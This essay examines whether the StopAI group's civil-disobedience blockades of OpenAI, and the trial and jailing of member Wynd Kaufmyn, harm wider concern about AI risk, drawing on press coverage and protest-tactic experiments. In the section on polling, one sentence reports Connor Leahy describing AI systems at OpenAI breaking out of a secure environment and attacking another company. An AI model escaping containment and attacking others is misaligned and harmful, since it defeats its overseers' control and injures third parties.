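# Does StopAI's civil disobedience at OpenAI discredit concern about AI risk?

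## The blockades, the trial and what is in dispute

StopAI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Its members think such a system would probably cause human extinction. Between October 2024 and February 2025, they blocked the doors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In August 2026, one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail for the blockades.

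StopAI practices civil disobedience, which is open, nonviolent law-breaking for a political end by people who accept the legal consequences. Concern about AI risk is the view that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, including human extinction, and that governments should act on it. This concern extends well beyond StopAI to professors, lobbyists and legislators, who press it by lawful means. Critics fear that the blockades make others who share the concern easier to dismiss. Supporters think the blockades win attention that letters and briefings do not.

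### Who they are and what they want

Most of the group once lived together in a house in West Oakland, KQED reported in *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* (2025). Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, moved from Seattle to found the group. His co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, left two teenage children in Miami to join the effort. Kaufmyn had taught at City College of San Francisco for some 40 years. Reichstadter had done this kind of protest before. In June 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., over the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Both founders had earlier belonged to the lawful campaign for a pause in AI development, until Holly Elmore, head of PauseAI US, "kicked them out" over law-breaking, as she told Fortune for *Pause AI and Stop AI*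 (2026).

StopAI demands much more than a pause. The undated *Stop AI Proposal* asks governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI and destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It would first outlaw any neural network trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, then lower the cap to 10^12, ten trillion times less. The group seems to have confused two quantities, since the proposal compares the lower cap with the speed of a 2011 IBM computer, in operations per second, while the cap applies to the total operations used in training. A current phone performs 10^12 operations in about a second, so taken literally the rule would forbid nearly every neural network in use. The group also wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to set up a federal agency whose staff must believe that controlling a superintelligence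 is impossible.

These demands make it harder to tell whether the blockades discredit concern about AI risk, because someone who thinks poorly of StopAI may be objecting to the demands rather than the blockades.

StopAI plans to use civil disobedience to spread the word and build a mass movement. It cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth for the claim that peaceful movements very often succeed once 3.5% of a country's population takes an active part, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. The group also cites Just Stop Oil, a British climate group known for roadblocks, as proof that far fewer people can win a demand. It promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does.

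### From the first sit-in to the jail sentence

An organiser announced the first blockade in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write. The sit-in would begin at noon on October 21, 2024, at the gate of OpenAI's office on Florida Street. The organiser expected police to arrest the protesters, who would return to the gate after each release until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The organiser conceded that climate activists had tried that defence "with mixed results". A win might leave the group free to block AI offices and data centers as often as it liked.

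StopAI members were already facing charges from 2024 when they returned on February 22, 2025, this time to OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles while Kirchner, on a bullhorn, invited onlookers to join "this act of civil disobedience". The protesters sat down in front, and OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused to move, and the police issued citations and cut the chain.

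The February action took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed. The organiser's post had described the blockades partly as obstruction, "a thorn in OpenAI's side", and StopAI claims in its proposal that a small group could "very easily" halt AI development by repeatedly barricading entrances. But chaining a closed office delays very little AI development, so any effect the action had came through the people who heard about it.

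StopAI's most widely reported moment came during the criminal case in November 2025, when a member of the defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to testify while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. Altman's lawyers moved to quash the subpoena, and a court did so in December. By then Kirchner, one of StopAI's founders, had left the group, and authorities had attributed to him a threat that put OpenAI's offices into lockdown on November 21.

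Accounts of the case often misdate the trial to 2025. The error probably comes from the hearing of November 21, 2025, which reporters attended as the start of the trial. Levy (2025), reporting for the radio station KALW, called it "Friday's trial" but added that it ended in a postponement to December 5. The court then moved the date again, to January 29. The blockades and the arrests for them took place in 2024 and early 2025. Kaufmyn's trial, the first of a StopAI member in San Francisco, took place in 2026, and the District Attorney's Office announced the verdict on June 9.

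The jury found her guilty of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot. The first of these convictions may no longer stand. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert dismissed that charge "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Later press reports still listed it.

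Whether the judge allowed the necessity defence is unclear. On the morning Kaufmyn was due in court, she said that Mishaan would argue for it and that she hoped to subpoena Altman again if the judge agreed. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported the request but no ruling. Two later details suggest that the jury at least heard about the danger of AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, testified as an expert witness for the defence. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* ("First in the world", 2026), reported that jurors did not accept that the fear of superintelligence justified breaking the law. The jury could have weighed the defence and rejected it, or heard Russell but been legally unable to acquit on those grounds. StopAI had billed the trial as the first time that "a jury of normal people"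 would consider the extinction threat, but the available evidence doesn't show whether these jurors had to decide anything about it.

Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and guessed she would get 30 days. The judge gave her 14, which in practice meant seven because each day in custody earns two days of credit. The judge also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began the sentence on Friday, August 14, 2026, at age 69, as IBTimes UK reported in *Regain Your Humanity* (2026). Several outlets described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI. That is right only if "jailed" means sentenced to jail after a conviction, because Reichstadter had been in the same county jail eight months earlier.

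Police arrested him outside OpenAI on December 4, 2025, for allegedly breaking a judge's order to keep away, and the jail was holding him without bond the next day. He was free by the time of Kaufmyn's trial, when he spoke beside her on the steps of City Hall. The outcome of his own charges is unknown. Gazetteer SF called Kaufmyn the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco, and its report on her sentence does not say how his case ended. Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its focus from company executives to the city's legislators, since "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

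### The objection and the reply

The case against the blockades holds only if three claims are true: people who know little about AI risk judge it by whichever advocates they happen to see, they dislike people who block doors, and they extend that dislike to the cause. If they dislike only StopAI, the blockades don't harm the cause, however unpopular they make the group.

An early version of this worry came from a commenter under the organiser's post, before anyone had sat down at the gate. The commenter objected to StopAI's press release, which put the chance that human-level AI would cause extinction at over 99%, in bold and red. The commenter predicted that readers would see only that number, find that few experts believe it, even among those worried about AI, and write the group off as an "easily dismissible crank". "It will hurt your cause", the commenter wrote. The organiser broadly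 agreed, and had already distanced the post from the release's suggestion that such AI might arrive within the year. The complaint was about wording rather than blockades, but the feared mechanism is the same. Elmore's refusal to have law-breakers in PauseAI US can naturally be read as a policy based on the same worry.

The opening claim, about visibility, looks weaker for StopAI than it would for a larger group. About 20 people, most of them members, came to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. People who have never heard of StopAI can hardly judge concern about AI risk by what it does. The subpoena and the jailing did reach a national audience, so any harm would have to come mostly from a few such episodes.

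Defenders of the blockades argue that AI risk gets too little attention. Reichstadter told KQED that blocking OpenAI's doors has "gotten attention around the world", and he also credited the blockades with the subpoena. Connor Leahy runs the US arm of ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers on superintelligence. He was not defending blockades, but in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* he called awareness the "number one bottleneck", because most people he talks to in Congress have not heard of the issue. If he is right, being disliked may harm a cause less than being unknown. Critics, however, fear that the blockades attract the wrong kind of attention. Researchers on protest call this trade-off the activist's dilemma.

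Another reply to the critics is that people can dislike a tactic and still take in the message. A second commenter on the Forum made a similar argument: climate activists have succeeded despite talking of extinction without much scientific support, so the public may care less about expert agreement than the critics suppose. Others in the thread doubted that climate groups base their case on extinction.

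The radical flank effect is the effect that a movement's more radical groups have on support for its moderate ones. It is positive if support for the moderates rises, for instance because a request for a pause sounds mild next to a demand to destroy every large model, and negative if support falls because the public lumps the groups together. The Democracy Now! broadcast shows what a positive effect might look like. It opened with Kaufmyn speaking from jail and then gave Leahy a long interview, mostly about why superintelligence is dangerous, in which he also called for making its creation a crime. Leahy might have been interviewed anyway. The idea comes from the study of social movements, and StopAI does not rely on it in its proposal or the Forum post, where the aim is to recruit the public directly.

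Some supporters justify direct action as self-defence rather than by its effects. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, urged people at Kaufmyn's press conference to take direct nonviolent action because the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". Kaufmyn, who spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, asked what anyone else who believed that would do. This argument has force, but effects still matter, because a person acting to prevent extinction has every reason to care whether the action makes prevention less likely.

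### Four things the blockades could discredit

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "discredit" to mean different things. The blockades could damage StopAI's own reputation, make people less inclined to believe that advanced AI is dangerous, reduce support for regulating it, or hurt the standing of moderate groups such as PauseAI US and ControlAI, whose staff need lawmakers to take their calls.

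These can change independently, even in opposite directions. A commuter may find the protesters a nuisance and still believe that AI is dangerous. A legislator may favor regulation but avoid meeting any group whose name resembles StopAI's. People can also sympathize with the group without supporting its demands. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI Intensify*, condemned Kaufmyn's imprisonment on free-expression grounds on behalf of a human-rights organisation, but did not ask for a ban on AI.

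Support for regulation was already high before the first blockade. StopAI often cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence, but the organiser of the October sit-in pointed out that answering a poll commits nobody to anything. On that view, the blockades were meant to make people who already agreed care enough to act. A study that measures only agreement could miss that effect, and it could also miss the harm if the protests left opinion unchanged but made supporters embarrassed to speak up.

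Whether AI is dangerous depends on what the systems can do and whether anyone can control them, so nothing the protesters do is evidence about it. People with no time to study the matter use advocates' credibility as a shortcut, and they can reasonably give less weight to a group that overstates its case. But they would still have Russell's reasons to consider, which are no weaker because he testified for someone who broke the law. The dispute over StopAI is therefore about how seeing or reading about a blockade affects what people believe and support.

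## How AI-risk groups, the press and the public reacted

The groups closest to StopAI rejected its tactics before its first blockade. Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023 to campaign lawfully for a pause in frontier AI development. PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, campaigns for the same thing in America. Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to obstruct AI companies illegally. After the leadership refused, the two men founded StopAI in 2024.

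### Keeping a distance

In November 2025, after reports that Kirchner might attack OpenAI's staff, PauseAI US issued a statement condemning violence and calling StopAI "a completely separate organization". It also set out its own rules. Volunteers sign a promise to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers check protest signs for anything that might suggest violence, even a picture of blood, and assign someone to keep the sidewalk clear. PauseAI US acknowledged one joint protest with Kirchner, outside OpenAI in February 2024, but said it had never worked with StopAI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum reprinted the statement alongside WIRED's article on the threat.

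This caution is partly about reputation. Elmore told Fortune that her group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid being associated with extreme views. But she broke with the two founders before the first blockade, so she was anticipating damage rather than responding to it.

PauseAI, the international group, has had less to say about StopAI. Its newsletter *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* included one neutral sentence about the subpoena to Altman. After the threat, PauseAI said it had no affiliation with Kirchner "or his organization", according to UnHerd. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, which followed attacks on Altman's home in 2026, condemned the violence without mentioning StopAI. In it, the group said that it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they would fail. Someone with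 a similar ethical objection could avoid StopAI even if the blockades were helping.

Elmore's group, PauseAI US, makes its own version of the flank argument. It told donors on a fundraising page that most of its good effect would probably come from making "more moderate AI Safety measures more possible". So it hopes to make other groups' requests look mild, but doesn't want StopAI to do the same for it. These positions are consistent only if breaking the law is what makes a radical group harmful rather than useful.

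StopAI still had some respectable allies among AI-risk advocates after the blockades. At a StopAI press conference, Krueger called for direct action. StopAI's press coordinator, Valerie Sizemore, told Gazetteer SF that Krueger's nonprofit, Evitable, is loosely affiliated with the group. Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn's defence.

StopAI gave other safety groups reasons to dislike it besides its blockades. In February 2025, the same month as the chained-door protest at OpenAI, a StopAI protester jumped on stage at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for a movement that funds much AI safety work. The protester called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer and insulted the audience. Shah chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April a protester started shouting at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI who warns about its dangers. Transformer's *A brief guide to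 the groups protesting over AI* lists both incidents, along with StopAI's criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known campaigner against superintelligence. If safety researchers are cool toward StopAI, these attacks may be as much the reason as the blockades.

### The threat that locked down OpenAI

In autumn 2025, StopAI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, and began to broaden its message beyond extinction. Hall thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". According to UnHerd, the change apparently frustrated Kirchner, who stormed out of a planning meeting in November. He came back to ask for access to the group's money and, when he didn't get it, struck Hall several times. Hall said Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

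Kirchner apologised. StopAI expelled him, told the police he might be dangerous and alerted security staff at the big AI companies. On the morning of November 21, members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. Just before 11 a.m., police received a 911 call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. The company told its San Francisco staff to stay inside and to take off their badges when they left.

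It is uncertain what Kirchner threatened. Callers told police that he had talked of going to OpenAI's offices to "murder people", but StopAI said it knew of no specific threat. UnHerd attributed the lockdown to a precautionary call from a StopAI member. If that is right, the police were acting on the group's own fears about Kirchner, and its warning led to the worst headline in its history. StopAI was still right to warn them. Nobody in the group had seen Kirchner again by the time Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026.

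The group handled the publicity less well. It ended its public statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader on the Forum called this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of its co-founder. StopAI had invited reporters to the courthouse steps that morning to hear the defendants in the blockade case, including Kirchner, but the press focused on the lockdown instead.

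### The attack on Altman's home

The man accused of attacking Altman's home in April 2026 belonged to neither StopAI nor PauseAI. Prosecutors allege that early on April 10, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb that set a gate on fire, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. No one was hurt. Federal officials said he carried a document that discussed humanity's "impending extinction" by AI and described a plan to kill Altman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). In May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which include attempted murder, and his lawyer blamed a mental health crisis, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

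Most of his known contact with activists was with PauseAI, which forbids law-breaking. He had joined its public forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to StopAI, he introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

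Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the questions began. She told Fortune that people had "really smeared" her group by linking it to the attack. This is the clearest case on record of a lawful AI-risk group suffering for someone else's conduct. That conduct was a firebombing, however, and PauseAI US's strict rules about blockades did not protect the group.

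StopAI condemned the attack and said that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements" and that it had removed both founders in 2025. Sizemore said some members were anxious about being linked to the attack. She thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". The two violent episodes offer little support for that idea. Kirchner had helped to create such an outlet and, according to Hall, gave up on it. Moreno-Gama found StopAI's forum but left once he learned the rules.

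### Does talk of doom radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks both episodes were foreseeable. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether StopAI was "creating the next Unabomber". A year later, in her Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, she argued that people who believe extinction is close will regard almost any sacrifice as small, and that a group that keeps raising the stakes will eventually push a vulnerable member too far. She quotes Kirchner saying in 2024 that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". She also quotes a post from the same year that is hard to reconcile with StopAI's promise of nonviolence. In it, Reichstadter wrote that if AI developers were treated in proportion to the danger they pose, "many would have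 a bullet put through their head".

Some people around StopAI partly agree with her. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, responded to Kirchner's disappearance by asking activists to stop saying that AI may kill everyone by 2027. Kaufmyn also worried that dread of catastrophe had driven Kirchner away.

Still, two men are weak evidence for a general rule. Many people have heard that AI could cause extinction, some of them from the heads of AI companies, and almost none have attacked anyone. Both men were also reportedly in mental distress, and another cause might have drawn them in. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time. Even rare violence can matter a great deal, and Weiss-Blatt's argument requires only a few listeners to react badly. But she objects to the message, so giving up blockades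 would not answer her. Her objection applies as much to a professor who predicts extinction in a lecture as to a protester who predicts it while sitting in a doorway, and she also applies it to PauseAI and Yudkowsky.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, replied that people too easily conflate groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want to regulate or pause it. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, and that ignoring them is more dangerous. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who objected to how employers introduced machines and turned violent when nobody listened. His distinction is sound, but StopAI doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is nonviolent but wants most large AI models destroyed by law. The two views are also compatible,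 since frightening language could lead a few people to violence while officials' indifference leads others to it.

Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, took a position between them. Covarrubias thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack, but said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme acts, so preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

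### What officials said

After the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, whose office was prosecuting the StopAI blockaders, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. NonZero Newsletter reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, linked the attack to "the Doomers" and their bleak opinion of humanity. Mother Jones (2026) reported that Altman had at first suggested that a critical investigative article about him had caused the attack.

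Krishnan and Lehane held a whole school of thought responsible for one person's act, which is what critics of StopAI fear. But they did so without mentioning StopAI in these remarks, and both already had reasons to oppose the "doomers", Lehane as an OpenAI executive and Krishnan as a technology investor. Their comments may have won over some listeners, but they are poor evidence that anyone changed sides.

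No lawmaker in this coverage cites StopAI as a reason to regulate AI or to leave it alone. This is only weak evidence that none did, because the reporters were covering protests and violence rather than legislation. But it fits Connor Leahy's experience that most people he meets in Congress have not heard of the underlying issue. Legislators who don't know the argument about superintelligence are unlikely to have an opinion on StopAI.

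### What the press covered

The press covered StopAI in bursts. Only one outlet attended the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and she blamed the low turnout partly on short notice. The subpoena and the lockdown made national headlines, and news sites abroad then covered the jailing.

The tone of press coverage depended on the episode. Two weeks after the lockdown, Politico ran an article headlined "The 'unhinged' group at the edge of the AI debate", which the encyclopedia entry *Stop AI* lists among its references. In August 2026 the headlines were about the jailing of an older woman, as in Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). IBTimes UK put Kaufmyn's plea to AI executives, "Regain your humanity", in its headline, and ynet quoted her at the top of its story as saying that she was not the one who should be in jail. These headlines present her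 as a curiosity, perhaps a sympathetic one, rather than a menace. If StopAI has discredited anyone through the press, the Kirchner episode probably contributed more than the blockades did.

Democracy Now! let her speak at the greatest length. In the clip it aired of her speaking from jail, she said that AI may kill everyone, but spent longer on the war in Gaza, surveillance, fascism and lost jobs. She also said that technology executives expect to be "uploaded and made immortal". In the interview that followed, the hosts never asked Leahy about StopAI, so he neither defended nor disowned the blockades.

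Reporters did not always distinguish between the groups. Fortune introduced PauseAI and StopAI together as "the anti-AI groups facing questions" after the firebombing, though the article later explained the split. Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both, told her readers not to confuse StopAI with PauseAI or ControlAI. Outlets also disagreed about whether Reichstadter still belonged to StopAI. UnHerd reported that he had left in August 2025, while Gazetteer SF, which saw him speak at the press conference, described him as currently affiliated. Casual readers are unlikely to distinguish the groups any better than reporters did.

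Activists also drew attention to AI risk without breaking the law. In September 2025 Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Business Insider and The Verge covered it, and another activist began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. ControlAI paid for publicity. One sponsored YouTube video drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A documentary made with StopAI had about 60,000 views before its producer took it down. View counts don't measure persuasion, but these weaken the claim that activists need blockades to get attention for AI risk.

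### Why polls cannot settle it

In an NBC News poll that Fortune (2026) reported in April, 26% of US voters had a positive view of AI and 46% had a negative one. Most of the pessimism that pollsters find comes from more immediate worries than AI risk, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. A single poll also can't show whether opinion changed. Measuring that would require asking the same question before October 2024 and again after the blockades, the trial and the jailing.

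Even perfect national polls would probably miss StopAI's effect, because too few people know the group. Suppose that 5% of Americans had heard of it, and that support for regulating AI fell by 10 percentage points among them, which would be a large drop. National support would fall by 5% of 10 points, or half a point. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the margin on the difference between two such polls is more than 4. Each poll would need roughly 77,000 respondents to bring that second margin down to half a point.

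By the same calculation, the polls would also miss a benefit of half a point. A shift of that size would represent more than a million American adults. Unchanged polls would therefore rule out a national backlash, but StopAI could still have done harm on a smaller scale.

Larger samples would not solve the other problem, that many other events could also have shaped opinion. In 2026 AI executives kept warning of mass job losses. Leahy described an incident that summer in which AI systems at OpenAI broke out of a secure environment and attacked another company. Residents across the country fought new data centers, and Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, described arrests all over the United States. In August, police arrested 13 students who had occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. Wilkins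 (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, named the organisers as QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Someone who vaguely remembers activists being dragged out of OpenAI could easily be thinking of that protest rather than one of StopAI's.

A pollster could instead compare people who had heard of StopAI with people who had not. But people who follow AI news closely are more likely to have heard of it, and their views on AI probably differed from other people's before the protests began.

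## What experiments on protest tactics show

A survey experiment avoids the problem that people who have heard of a protest already differ from those who haven't. Researchers randomly assign each person to read one of several texts, then ask everyone the same questions. With several hundred people per text, random assignment spreads news readers, conservatives and worriers almost evenly across the groups. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the texts.

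Most studies have one group read about a blockade and a comparison group read about a peaceful march, which tests whether activists would do better to march. In a few, the comparison group reads no story, which tests whether coverage of a blockade is better than no coverage. The second comparison matters more to StopAI's defenders, who complain that AI risk gets too little attention.

No published experiment appears to have tested a protest about AI. The evidence comes from other causes, mostly climate change and animal rights.

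### Why blockades can backfire

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) is the critics' best-known evidence. It reports six experiments, which had 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. Participants read about movements that used either moderate or extreme tactics. Extreme tactics are those that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. Blocking a highway counts, so chaining an office door probably does too. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics. In five, they also supported its central cause less, which is the result that should worry StopAI.

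In a scenario that closely resembles a blockade of OpenAI, anti-abortion activists blocked the entrance to a clinic, and support for them fell even among conservatives, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Liberals also became less supportive of protesters who stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a rally. If people react similarly to protests about AI, the blockades could put off those who already worry about it.

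Feinberg and his colleagues propose that observers judge the action immoral and so feel less emotional connection to the protesters. The observers then stop seeing the protesters as people like themselves, and withdraw their support. The researchers expect less damage to causes that the public has argued about for decades, because opinions on those are hard to change. AI risk is a new issue to most people, so it may lack that protection.

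Activists seem not to expect this. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they generally believed these tactics would raise popular support. So StopAI members' confidence in their methods is poor evidence that the methods work.

The largest test also supports the critics' view. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, with a plan the researchers published before collecting data. It tested reactions to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, the extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme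 actions caused larger drops. Of the four, occupying an office is closest to what StopAI did, and it was presumably among the less damaging to support.

Animal-rights protest can also hurt its own cause, at least briefly. The British organisation Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, often sympathetically, tested several campaigns and messages on 4,757 people in *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*. It found that disruptive protests may worsen people's attitudes to animals and reduce both their support for changing how society treats animals and their willingness to act. Blockades of KFC drive-throughs were among the less effective tactics. All the participants already cared more than average about animals, and the researchers expected a representative sample to react worse.

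Social Change Lab also has evidence that the harm a protest does to public attitudes fades. It polled people just before and just after the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, in April 2023. Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that the more people had heard about the protest, the more they had thought about animal welfare, but the less they agreed that society needed to change how it uses animals for entertainment. That harm was limited to people who already had rather unfavorable views of animals, but they were much the larger group. Six months later, the link between hearing about the protest and holding worse attitudes had disappeared, a result also reported in *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* (Ostarek, Klein and colleagues, 2025).

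This follow-up was a poll, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments. Attitudes to animals were better six months after the race than before it, but Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest* cautions that something other than the protest could explain the improvement. If people forget their anger at a blockade within six months, they may also forget what the protest was about.

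### How a radical group can help a moderate one

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) provides the best evidence for StopAI's supporters. Willer and Feinberg were also two of the three researchers behind the activist's dilemma. The study tested how a radical group affects the reputation of a moderate one. In the larger of its experiments, 1,656 people read about two invented climate groups. Some read that Climate Action Today held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that its members damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of Global Warming Warning, a group that lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully.

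Reading about the stone-throwing increased support for the peaceful group, Global Warming Warning. Support averaged 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about the stones, against 69.3 among those who had read about the marches. Willingness to attend the group's events or sign its petitions was also higher, at 53.1 against 48.9. In a 1,116-person experiment on animal-rights groups, support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Both gains in support are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. With a gain of that size, a random person who had read about the radical tactics would be more supportive than a random person from the other group roughly 54 times in 100.

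Simpson and his colleagues attribute the gain to contrast, since a group with petitions looks reasonable next to people throwing stones. Participants did rate Global Warming Warning's tactics as less radical, even though its description never changed, and they then identified with the group and supported it more. There was also slight evidence of the opposite reaction, guilt by association. Some of the gain came through participants' belief that other people backed Global Warming Warning, and once the researchers accounted for this statistically, the remaining effect of the stone-throwing was negative. The researchers measured these reactions rather than assigning them at random, so the order of the steps is less certain than the overall result.

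Climate Action Today's goals affected support for the moderate group, Global Warming Warning, much less than its tactics did. Half the participants read that Climate Action Today wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and the other half that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, but support for Global Warming Warning did not differ significantly between them. This counts against the idea that StopAI's demand to destroy every large model will make a pause in AI development sound mild. It is also a problem for PauseAI US, because if these results carry over to AI, law-breaking has the effect that the group expects its demands to have.

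In the animal-rights experiment, a radical demand reduced support for the group making it about twice as much as radical tactics did. Demanding an end to all human use of animal products lowered support from 4.46 to 2.53 out of 7, while radical tactics lowered it from 3.94 to 2.99. StopAI's demands may therefore reduce support for it more than its blockades do.

There are good reasons to doubt that StopAI produces the same benefit. The radical animal-rights activists blocked offices, but they also doused delivery trucks in blood and entrails, and some advocated violence. People sitting in front of a chained door may not be shocking enough to make PauseAI US look moderate by comparison. The French experiment found no benefit to a moderate climate group, even though one of the protests in the experiment damaged infrastructure.

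Participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and his colleagues say makes people more likely to contrast them. Someone who hears about StopAI in February and PauseAI US in June may remember only that AI protesters seemed strange. The researchers expect a moderate group to gain more if it disowns the radicals, as PauseAI US has, and less if opponents convince the public that the groups are all the same. Sriram Krishnan's remark about "the doomers" might have that effect.

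### Disliking the protesters, keeping the cause

*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) reports a German experiment that isolates the effect of a blockade unusually well. The researchers gave 1,698 people a realistic news report about climate activists outside the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version, the activists demonstrated in a park beside the building. In another, they blocked the street next to it, and in a third, a driver also attacked them during the blockade. The researchers preregistered the study and kept the rest of the story as similar as they could.

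Support for the protesters' actions fell sharply, from an average of 8.0 on an 11-point scale when they stayed in the park to 5.9 when they blocked the street and 5.6 when the driver attacked them. Support for their demands barely changed, nor did feelings toward Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group, or intentions to vote for the Greens. So the protest neither hurt moderates by association nor helped them by contrast. The sample was two-thirds male and leaned left, but the results were much the same among drivers and right-wing voters.

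Of the people who read about the park, 23% later said the activists had blocked a street, which weakens the finding. German readers already strongly associated climate protesters with gluing themselves to roads, and one invented article may not have been enough to change that. Most Americans have no impression of StopAI, so a first article about it could influence them more, in either direction.

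Jarren Nylund, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and colleagues found that disruption could even help the cause (Anthropocene, *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025). They had 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain read about either a rally with placards or a blockade with spray paint. Both samples judged the blockaders more immoral and supported them less, as Feinberg's theory predicts. But in the British sample, the blockade also raised concern about climate change and the intention to act on it. It made no difference whether the activists targeted a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a place where ordinary people shop. StopAI therefore can't assume that the public will forgive a blockade because it targets the company responsible.

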